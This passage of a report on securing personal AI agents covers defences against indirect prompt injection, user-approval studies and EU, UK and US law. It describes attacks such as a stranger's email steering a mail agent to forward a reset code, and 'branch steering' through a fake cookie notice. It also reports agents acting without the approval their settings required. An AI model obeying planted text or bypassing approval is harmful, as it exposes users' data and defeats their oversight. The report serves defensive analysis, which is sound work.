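The questions make sense only if GAAP has a short description of what each tool does with data, for example that an email goes to the person in the "to" field. Without these descriptions, GAAP might have to ask the user whether she agrees to share all her files with everyone she can email. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will write and check the descriptions in public, as they do with other security software.

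Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP by combining 20 tasks with seven attacks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the attacks got data out of GAAP. All seven worked on at least some tasks against an agent without defences, and five worked against an agent whose actions a second model judged. The researchers designed this test themselves because existing benchmarks put private data in the user's request, where GAAP doesn't protect it. To protect her age, a user would have to write "given my age" instead of stating it, which many people will forget to do.

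GAAP loses much less usefulness than CaMeL because its model can look at some results and make a new plan. It did about as well as the undefended agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks. In both tests, however, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure.

| Cost | Agent without defences | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |
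| Model fees for both benchmarks | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Questions to the user per task, in a separate test of 100 tasks | Not measured | 1.5 |

Without stored permissions, GAAP would have asked 3.8 questions per task. But 80 of those 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, so stored permissions were unusually likely to apply. Someone who uses an agent for more varied tasks would probably see more questions.

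In one failure, the agent had to find a recent email about resetting a password. The quarantined model selected a message from a suspicious sender, and the plan used it. GAAP isn't designed to prevent such mistakes, because it protects the confidentiality of data, not the correctness of the agent's actions.

Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw keeps even more data away from the model. When the agent reads something sensitive, a gateway stores the original and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. The model can plan to "send invoice 42 to the approver" without having the invoice itself. A separate program approves that exact request and looks up the invoice only when it is ready to send. If the model changes the recipient after approval, the request no longer matches the approval and nothing is sent.

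On AgentDojo, with both agents using the small model GPT-4o-mini, 0.64% of attacks succeeded against SecureClaw and 31.48% against an undefended agent. SecureClaw completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1% for the undefended agent. The summaries may be a weak point. They replace web addresses and account numbers with placeholders, which would hide a reset link, but a six-digit code might remain unless the gateway recognises it.

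### Can a fixed plan cope with real tasks?

*Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a March 2026 position paper by Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, is the most direct criticism of these designs. Most of the researchers work at Nvidia, and one of them, Kai Greshake, led the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection. They want software to limit what agents do, but they argue that a plan and a policy written before the agent starts work can't cover realistic tasks.

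A fixed plan can fail even when no one is attacking the agent. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales figures, but the online service it planned to use has moved, as the error message shows. A person would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed request. Developers can write alternatives into the plan, but they can't foresee every error, and an attacker may be able to influence which alternative the agent takes.

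A fixed policy can be too strict for one request and too loose for another. CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's payment tool requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user says "pay the bill from this company", the policy blocks the payment because the account details are in the company's email. If she says "pay Joe back for the flowers", the policy allows the recipient, but the agent may look up the price on the web. An attacker who controls that page can raise the amount, and the policy doesn't check it.

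A stricter rule could refuse amounts from untrusted sources, as one of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules does, but then the agent couldn't look up the price of the flowers. Geambasu and colleagues raise the same problem with Bob's Airbnb recommendation, since a policy written in advance can't account for the shared document linked in his email.

Xiang and colleagues think benchmarks have hidden this problem. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. Two other results support their view. The AgentDyn paper reports that CaMeL scored 0% on its benchmark, and Stanley and colleagues found that their agent recovered most of its lost usefulness once it could replan.

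One proposal is to let the agent revise its plan and permissions, but to control how outside text affects the revision. Ordinary code should enforce every rule that people can write down. A model may judge decisions that depend on meaning, provided that it sees only a structured description of the proposed change and never the attacker's own words.

Applied to the dinner example, the judging model might receive one of these two proposals:

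- Add a step to read a document. The link came from the friend's message.
- Add a search for a password code and send the result to a new address. The instruction came from an unknown sender.

The judge could reject the second proposal without reading the stranger's carefully worded passage, so the stranger would have little chance to influence the decision. If a proposal were ambiguous, the system would ask the user.

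This seems a sensible compromise. Xiang and colleagues openly accept that letting a model make security decisions rules out a complete proof of security, and they aim to make attacks difficult instead. Their paper contains no experiment, so nobody knows yet how often such a judge would be wrong. Even a structured description has to contain some details from outside, such as a sender's name or a document's title, and an attacker can choose those.

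Someone also has to decide what the rules should say. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a company's policies, the agent's job description and its configuration. A model then checks whether the agent's actions fit the resulting profile. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, this check distinguished good runs from bad ones somewhat better than AlignmentCheck did, scoring 0.949 against 0.909 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But home users have no company policy to start from, and a profile for a personal mail agent would have to allow searching and sending mail, the only two actions the stranger needs.

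Geambasu and colleagues propose a shared store of procedures that developers, or AI systems acting as developers, have designed and tested against attacks in advance, so that rules don't have to be written for each request. For Bob's recommendation, the mail program might show a "Book this Recommendation" button, but only for trusted booking sites. A hijacked model could put the button on the wrong email, but it couldn't forward the inbox. The idea suits common jobs such as answering an invitation. It depends on users wanting the same things often enough to justify the work, which the researchers don't test.

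### False data

Planning before reading works well against instructions hidden in what the agent reads, because following them would require a step that isn't in the plan. It does much less against false data, which can change what an existing step does. For example, in the forged version of the dinner message, the stranger pretends to be the friend with a new email address and asks where the user lives.

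| Design | An instruction to forward the reset code | The friend's forged "new address" | A false detail in an action the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models without policies | Stopped if the plan has no such step | Not stopped if the plan takes the address from the mail | Not stopped |
| CaMeL with policies | Stopped | Refused, or referred to the user | Stopped only if a policy covers that detail |
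| GAAP | User decides | User decides | Not stopped |
| SecureClaw | Stopped if the policy excludes the recipient | Stopped if the policy excludes the recipient | Stopped only if a policy covers that detail |

These entries assume correct policies and labels, unlike the normal version of CaMeL in the test by Choi and colleagues, which lost some labels.

The last column is the hardest case. If a false bill arrives where the user told her agent to look, an agent that acts on it is doing what she asked. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model write a small checking program for each step before the model sees the data. The program might accept a revenue figure only from a certain cell of a table and ignore the surrounding text. This would stop an attacker who can add a paragraph to the page, but not one who can edit the table.

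Limits are also harder to enforce on agents that operate a screen. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but whether to allow a click at a given position depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole plan in advance, including what to do if, for example, a cookie notice appeared. The plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. With this approach, large models kept at most 57% of their usual performance on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

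A web page could not add steps to these plans, but it could influence which of the planned steps the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site, because closing cookie notices was part of the plan. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and checking with a second model, and designed attacks that show the limits of both defenses.

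### What products use

No major personal agent is known to run on a full version of CaMeL or GAAP. Products use simpler limits, which are easier to combine with a flexible agent.

In December 2025, Google described the protections for the agent in its Chrome browser. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The component that adds sites to these lists doesn't receive web content, so text on a page can't cause it to add that page's site. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page, much as Xiang and colleagues recommend. Chrome also asks for the user's approval before steps such as a payment.

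The lists would stop a malicious recipe page from sending the agent to the user's bank. They wouldn't stop the dinner message if she uses webmail, because the agent needs to read and type on that site. Protection would then depend on the critic, which is a model and can make mistakes, or on the user noticing the recipient.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, announced in February 2026, removes capabilities instead of judging actions. It limits ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of web pages, so ChatGPT can't leak data by requesting an address on the attacker's server. It also disables features for which OpenAI can't give firm guarantees. The mode would have blocked the route that the Grok attack used, but if a connected mail app can still send messages, the dinner message could leak data by email. OpenAI offered the mode first to organisations, whose administrators choose which connected apps still work,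 and planned a consumer version. It says most people don't need the mode.

The usual limit on agents that run on the user's own computer is a sandbox. Claude Code can restrict its commands to certain folders and internet addresses, and the operating system enforces both restrictions. Both are necessary because an agent with free access to files could find passwords, and one with free access to the internet could send them elsewhere. OpenClaw can also run its tools in an isolated container, but in early 2026 the owner had to switch this on.

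A sandbox could have limited the damage in the Auto Mode test described earlier, in which Claude Code summarised a web page and ran Johann Rehberger's code. It offers little protection when an agent holds a token for the user's mail. In the dinner example, the theft happens on the mail service's computers, through requests that the sandbox has to allow.

### Do standards require enforcement outside the model?

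None of the standards discussed earlier, including ETSI's EN 304 223 and the Model Context Protocol, requires suppliers to separate planning from untrusted text or to track where data came from.

NIST's voluntary tenets for agent identity come closer, because they call for access decisions that don't depend on what the model has read. But they focus more on who may use which resource than on what may happen to the data afterwards.

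NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue contains a control called information flow enforcement, which US federal agencies must apply to many of their systems. The control predates AI agents and doesn't cover how to label the contents of a model's context. The planned overlay for agents could cover this, but it wouldn't bind the company that supplies a household's mail agent.

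## Can the user's approval serve as the safeguard?

The user's approval can serve as the safeguard for a few important actions, if the user sees exactly what the agent is about to do. The Five Eyes agencies, Meta and Google recommend or use human approval for some risky actions. Approval could stop the dinner message. But people approve most requests from agents, and some attacks steal data without triggering a request.

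### What an approval can stop

Suppose the agent has to ask the user before it sends any email. She has told it to answer her friend, so she expects one request. She gets two, and the first is to send a code from a shop to an address she has never seen. If she reads it, she will probably refuse, and the theft will fail. She does not need to know about prompt injection to do this, because she knows what she asked for.

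User approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the software treated loading an image as part of displaying the answer, so the user had nothing to approve. In The Memory Heist, a user who had to approve every page Claude opened would have seen only ordinary links.

It also matters who writes the approval request, because a stranger who has misled the model can influence the wording if the model writes it. "Send the reply about Saturday?" sounds harmless even if the reply is going to the stranger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to use harmless-looking summaries in this way and to deliberately wear users down with requests.

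Even an accurate approval request may not protect the user from forged data. If the stranger's email has led the agent to treat a false address as the friend's new one, the user will see an unfamiliar address with a believable explanation for it.

### Do products ask?

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to approve or refuse actions. It opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.

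Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is fairly harmless because it stays in the user's account, but a user who chooses this setting would expect the software to ask every time. In Claude Cowork, the researchers could not revoke an old session's folder access from within the app.

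These products change quickly, so some of this may be out of date. But a user can't rely on approval unless she knows which actions require it.

### How people answer

Most of the figures come from programmers. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

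Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task, and partway through replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier had missed, so using both would have caught 943 instead of 937. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was replacing approval with the classifier. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Still, these problems can't easily explain such a large difference.

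The best evidence on ordinary users comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set standing rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

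| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

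The standing rules were meant to give people more control, but 81% of them were "ask", which only postponed the decision. The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action. Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. Participants in both groups reported feeling in control, as did those in a third group, where a model screened requests first.

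Nobody in the study faced an attacker or risked real money, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful. The results don't show how many people would approve sending a reset code to a stranger.

Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because more than a third of the actions they saw went beyond the task. Someone who has just refused one such action is likely to read the next request carefully. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous request among many routine ones. Attacks on a household are presumably rare too, so Anthropic's result may be the better guide to how carefully people read requests, even though its testers were programmers.

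Older research, which Yan and Michael and Roesner review, similarly found that people overlooked or misunderstood the permissions that phone apps requested, and often granted too much when they faced too many requests. More recently, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they often decided whether to check an agent's work based on whether it visibly functioned, and that a failure could "snap" them back to attention. A successful injection may cause no visible failure, since the friend still gets his answer.

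### Login fatigue and flight plans

NIST compares this "consent fatigue" to a known attack on logins. Many services ask for a second proof of identity after the password, often a tap on a phone notification. A thief who has the password can trigger notifications repeatedly until the owner taps "approve" without thinking. NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" in the same way when an agent asks for approval too often, to keep the work moving.

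An agent makes the attacker's job easier. The login thief has to send the flood of notifications himself, which may make the owner suspicious. The stranger in the dinner example doesn't have to send any, because the agent already sends routine requests, and needs only one careless tap. NIST also points out that thoughtless approvals undermine accountability, because the record shows that the user agreed. How much that approval counts against the user is a legal question.

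As a possible remedy, NIST mentions approved "flight plans", which it says AI model providers are working on. It doesn't explain in detail how they work. The Japanese technology site @IT interprets the idea as setting the range of permitted actions in advance and stopping an agent that leaves it. In the dinner example, the user might approve this plan:

1. Find the friend's latest message about Saturday.
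2. Check the calendar for that evening.
3. Send one reply to the friend's address in the address book.

The user approves the plan once, at the start, when she is thinking about the task and the model hasn't yet read the stranger's email. If ordinary software then holds the agent to the plan, as in CaMeL, the theft fails. Without that enforcement, the model can still depart from the plan she approved.

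Anthropic's data offer some support for asking users to approve whole plans. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about programming choices rather than security, but they suggest that people read plans.

Like other fixed plans, flight plans force the agent to stop or ask again when something unexpected turns up. A plan for an open-ended request would be so broad that it might permit the stranger's instructions. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask more questions at first and learn the user's preferences, as a new human assistant would. This could reduce later interruptions, but the software would have to keep a stranger's text from passing as one of her preferences.

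### The best case for approval

Only the user can answer some questions, however good the software is. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise "urgent" emails. One person means anything with a deadline tomorrow and another means messages with a certain label, so even a perfect model would have to ask. It would also have to ask whether a user wants to write to someone new.

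The agent therefore needs to save the user's attention for the questions that need it. It could reply to known contacts in existing threads without asking, and ask only before it does something she can't undo, such as paying a new shop or writing to a new address. She is more likely to read one such request a week than 50 a day. This is a reasonable inference from Anthropic's experiment, though nobody seems to have tested it on household mail.

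The approval request should come from software that the model can't influence. For the message to the stranger, it might show the full address, the exact text, and a warning that she has never written to this person and that the message contains a login code. The software can take all of this from the outgoing email, so the model doesn't have to describe anything.

The agent must also be unable to press the approval button itself. On phones, some agents operate the screen and answer permission pop-ups themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested instructions that told such agents to check whether the task needed each permission. With the most detailed instructions, agents granted almost none of the riskier permissions, but they also granted far fewer of the least risky ones, and the results varied between models and tasks. Requiring approval on a separate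 device or a protected system screen would be safer than relying on such instructions.

For actions that can be reversed, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A delay before sending email could also help, but only if the user is watching. If the agent writes to a new address at three in the morning, the software should hold the message until the user wakes up.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, supports this selective approach. It found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. It recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

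### Advice for users, and what it costs

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says that anyone whose assistant is connected to personal email, shopping or smart-home accounts is at risk. It recommends requiring explicit approval before an agent sends external emails, deletes data, changes permissions, runs code or makes financial or irreversible changes. It also recommends giving agents read-only access where possible and limiting what they can remember and spend.

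Most of this is good advice, but much of it assumes an organisation will carry it out. The centre recommends keeping an inventory of plug-ins, logging what the agent does and preparing a response to incidents. It also suggests that staff learn to recognise warning signs such as "ignore instructions", but the dinner message contains no such phrase.

Some advice from developers conflicts with the centre's. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its automated check would replace approval of each action as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A user who wanted to follow the centre's advice would have to change that default. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to companies' live systems, but it has no equally clear rule for a private mailbox.

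The evidence on the automated check is mixed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models with the check switched on. But only 0.09% succeeded with no added safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how much the check helps. Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code worked with the same kind of check active. User approval has serious weaknesses, but replacing it with a model doesn't remove the need for firm limits.

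Elsewhere, developers mostly tell users to keep agents away from sensitive things, as Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers do for browser agents. The main steps open to a private user are these:

| Step | Effect on the dinner message | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Use a separate mailbox for banks, shops and reset codes | The agent can't find the code | She has to change her address at every service and check two inboxes |
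| Give the agent read-only access | It can't email the code, though it might leak it through an image or link | She has to send every reply herself |
| Disconnect services she doesn't use | None on the mailbox, but a hijacked agent can reach less | She has to remember what is connected, and reconnect it when she needs it |
| Review the agent's memory | Doesn't stop the theft, but may remove instructions left for later | She has to do it regularly and notice entries that are false but plausible |

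The separate mailbox is probably the most effective of these against account theft, and it needs little attention once set up. But changing dozens of accounts could take a weekend, and the agent would still have access to her private letters. Read-only access is much easier to choose, if the product offers it, but many people want an agent to answer their mail.

### What should be a default?

A consumer can reasonably decide which accounts to connect and whether the agent may act while she is away, and she can read an occasional, clearly written warning. But it isn't reasonable to expect her to inspect memory files every week or judge whether an image address contains stolen data. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer from practitioners' discussions and sorted them into seven strategies, but few households will work through all seven.

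The supplier therefore has to provide the protections that need constant attention or technical knowledge, and switch them on from the start. For a mail agent, these should include at least the following:

- The agent can reply to known contacts, but needs approval to write to anyone new.
- Software hides reset codes and login links unless the user asks for one.
- Answers can't load images or open links that carry private data to outside servers.
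- Text from strangers can't create lasting memories without the user's agreement.
- Connections that she hasn't used for some time expire.

These defaults would also have drawbacks. Software that hides login codes will sometimes hide an ordinary message, and an agent that can't see the codes can't finish signing the user in to a shop. Someone who runs a small business from her inbox writes to new people all day and would soon tire of approving each new recipient.

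People switch off protections that annoy them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. A supplier can reduce the temptation by offering narrow exceptions, such as letting the agent write to new customers for one afternoon while the reset codes stay hidden.

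## What does the law require of those who supply personal agents?

General laws on data protection, product security and consumer rights require a company that supplies a personal agent to keep personal data reasonably secure, describe its product honestly and report certain breaches. None of the laws discussed here mentions indirect prompt injection or sets a maximum attack success rate. How far these laws protect a user against the dinner message depends on how regulators and courts interpret words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", which they have had few chances to do.

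The European Union has the most detailed rules.

| EU law | What it asks of suppliers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Secure personal data, build in protection, report breaches | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models, and test the most capable ones | 2 August 2025, with longer for older models |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
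| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people for some harm from defective software | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk systems resistant to attack | 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Design, sell and maintain secure products | 11 December 2027 |

### Data protection in the EU

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. When a user asks a hosted agent to reply to a friend, she decides the purpose. But the supplier decides how the agent searches her mail, what it remembers and which model processes the results, so the supplier is probably a controller for much of that work. Regulators look at who actually makes these decisions, even if the terms of service assign the roles differently.

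Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, and lets them consider cost and the state of the art. An agent that can read a whole mailbox carries a high risk. Researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022, so a supplier could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. It could argue that a design like CaMeL isn't yet an appropriate measure because it fails at many ordinary tasks. But it would struggle to explain why its software sends a reset code to an unknown address without a check, since adding one costs little.

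Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their products and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. An agent doesn't need password reset codes to answer a friend's message about Saturday, so hiding them unless the user asks for one is the kind of default that Article 25 favours, though it doesn't prescribe any particular measure.

Under Article 33, a controller must tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people too. The theft of the reset code would count as a breach, because it discloses personal data to someone with no right to it. But the supplier may not become aware of the theft, and so the 72 hours may not start, because its logs may show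 only a normal email from the user's account. If only researchers have exploited a flaw, on their own test accounts, there is no personal data breach to report.

A user can also claim compensation. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that it was inadequate. This helps users who can't inspect their supplier's systems. Regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any of Articles 25, 32 and 33.

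The GDPR doesn't apply to a person who processes data for purely personal or household purposes. The user may therefore let an agent read her friend's messages without taking on a controller's duties. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, which also has duties towards the friend. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that access to an inbox may involve personal data about people who have never used the service.

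Under the exemption, someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no duties as long as she uses it for private mail, though she would if she used it for her business's customers. The developers who publish the program normally receive none of her data, so they are probably neither controllers nor processors. The company that runs the model online has to protect the text it receives, but it didn't connect the model to her mailbox or choose the agent's settings. Quite possibly, then, nobody owes her an Article 32 duty for the agent as a whole.

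### Why the AI Act mostly passes personal agents by

Article 15 of the AI Act comes fairly close to a rule about prompt injection. It requires providers to make their systems resilient against attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs by exploiting weaknesses, and it mentions attacks specific to AI, such as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

But Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by purpose. These are either safety components in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, or systems for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Managing a private inbox isn't on the list, even though a hijacked mail agent could do its owner more harm than some high-risk systems could. A supplier that sold its agent for ranking job applicants would have to meet Article 15.

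The Act's rules for general-purpose models do apply to the models inside personal agents. Providers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

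This may lead to better injection tests, whose results could help a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. However, the duty to protect the model is largely a duty to stop thieves from copying it, so a provider could fully meet it and still sell a model that follows the stranger's instructions.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) suits personal agents better because it regulates products whatever their purpose. It will require most hardware and software with digital elements on the EU market to meet mandatory security requirements throughout their life, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

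An agent sold as a phone or desktop app is such a product. The Act also covers the supplier's own servers if the app can't work without them. An agent that people use only through a website may fall outside the Act. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is also outside it, although organisations that support such projects have some lighter duties. OpenClaw's position would depend on who supplies it and how they make money.

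The Act's essential requirements include several that bear on the dinner message. Based on an assessment of the risks, a manufacturer must:

- sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- give it a secure default configuration;
- protect data against unauthorised access and process only what the product needs;
- limit the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can get in, and reduce the damage from an incident;
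- fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years.

The rule on defaults could matter most to households. It would give an authority grounds to object to an agent that writes to any address without asking, even if the agent offers a setting to prevent this.

The Act sets stricter checks for some "important" products, including browsers, password managers, operating systems and general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home. This list clearly covers an AI browser but not a mail agent, although a mail agent that also controls the heating might count as a smart-home assistant. Makers of most other products may check for themselves that they comply. A browser maker may do so only if it follows a recognised standard; otherwise, an outside body must examine the product.

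In February 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards organisations for 41 such standards, with the product-specific ones due by 30 October 2026. The Commission must publish a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal before compliance with it creates a legal presumption that the product conforms. If the browser standard covers only the older kinds of browser flaw, an AI browser could pass with its worst weakness untested.

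**Is an injectable agent exploitable?** The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and calls it "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. On a literal reading, every agent that can follow a stranger's instructions has an exploitable vulnerability that its supplier knows about, so it could not go on sale from December 2027.

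That can't be what the legislators intended, and the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. Freshfields notes that neither the Commission's guidance nor a playbook from the EU's cybersecurity agency requires manufacturers to fix every known vulnerability as soon as it is discovered. But it would be just as odd if a supplier could exclude injection by calling it normal model behaviour, as some bug-bounty policies do.

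The more sensible reading is that exploitability depends on the whole product. A model's general tendency to follow planted text is a risk that the manufacturer has to assess and contain. A working route from a stranger's email to the user's data, like the one in EchoLeak, is an exploitable vulnerability. If software outside the model reliably blocks that route, the attacker can no longer use the weakness effectively, at least for that theft. This reading favors designs that limit what a model can do after it has been fooled, but an authority could interpret the law differently.

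The duty to report already applies. It covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026). The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* adds that the duty includes products already on the market, and that a manufacturer becomes "aware" when a prompt first assessment gives it reasonable certainty.

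Cato published ReLeak after this duty had begun, but knew of no affected customers. A manufacturer must give a 24-hour warning only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a demonstration by researchers isn't enough. Once there is such evidence, the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

The Commission's guidance on these requirements dates from 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), market surveillance authorities are expected to use it to interpret the requirements consistently.

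### The United Kingdom and the launch of Muse

When Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, British regulators had to apply general law to a specific personal agent. UK data protection law still contains duties much like those in the GDPR. The data regulator, the ICO, had begun work on agents in January with a report on how they might develop. The report covered the right problems, such as excessive data collection and unclear responsibility along the supply chain, but Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report was explicitly not guidance.

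The ICO set out its first expectations on the day of the launch. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes that suppliers must build in privacy from the start and be able to show continuously how they comply. He says changing access permissions may be a security risk. Full guidance is due in spring 2027, after at least one large product has reached the public.

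Until then, the ICO relies partly on cooperation. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting. Through it, the regulator may learn of problems that outsiders can't see. Meta could presumably leave the scheme, but the legal duties would still apply.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its guidance of 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, says that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The guidance is about agents that deal with a company's customers, such as a shop's refund bot. It doesn't settle what happens when a customer's own agent goes wrong.

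Under the CMA's (2026) statement on Muse, suppliers of personal agents must explain an agent's risks and limits, let people easily control its access and independence, and make their terms match their advertising. The terms should not surprise users about who is responsible if something goes wrong. A supplier that promises a "secure" assistant but disclaims all responsibility for hijacked actions in its terms would struggle to comply with these principles. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover, according to Ashurst's *Free agent?* (2026).

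Talks with the CMA before launch led Meta to change the British terms for its agent. El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, which relays a comparison by Politico, reports that the American terms for the same product generally cap Meta's liability at $250 and exclude losses from the agent's unauthorised actions as far as the law allows. The British terms have no cap, and Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that they commit Meta to "reasonable skill and care". No court has yet decided what reasonable care means for an agent that a stranger's email can redirect.

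The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) suggested testing Muse in its sandbox, a supervised trial environment, but Meta declined, according to Media Drum World. Meta said it had engaged constructively with the relevant regulators. The same article repeats a report that Muse had sent a message containing random bank balances. If the balances belonged to real people, sending them could be a personal data breach even without an attacker.

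### The United States

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and has protected consumers since 1938.

A security claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC brought a deception case against Zoom in 2020 over its claims about the encryption of its video calls. A supplier would take a similar risk if it said its agent "blocks prompt injection" but had tested it only on old attacks. A supplier that clearly admits the danger is much less likely to face a deception claim, even if its agent is no more secure.

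The FTC can act against poor security as an unfair practice even if the company made no false claims about it. The FTC has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A federal appeals court confirmed in the Wyndham hotel case of 2015 that weak data security can qualify as unfair.

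In the dinner example, the second condition would probably decide the matter. The supplier would say that the user chose to connect her mail and could have turned on approval for each message. The FTC could reply that she had no way to see the planted passage and that the supplier chose the default setting. A stolen account is a substantial injury, especially if the same flaw affects many people. But the FTC usually acts after the harm, and it normally can't fine a company for its first breach of Section 5.

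Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of her case, including the company's fault if the claim requires it. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999, under which an "electronic agent" can form a contract without anyone reviewing it. A shop might use that rule to hold a user to an order her agent placed.

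In the best-known lawsuit about a consumer agent, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that could shop in customers' Amazon accounts. The dispute is about whether the customer's permission is enough when the website objects. A ruling for Amazon would give websites more power to keep agents out, but it wouldn't settle who pays when a user's agent follows a stranger's instructions.

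### China's warnings about OpenClaw

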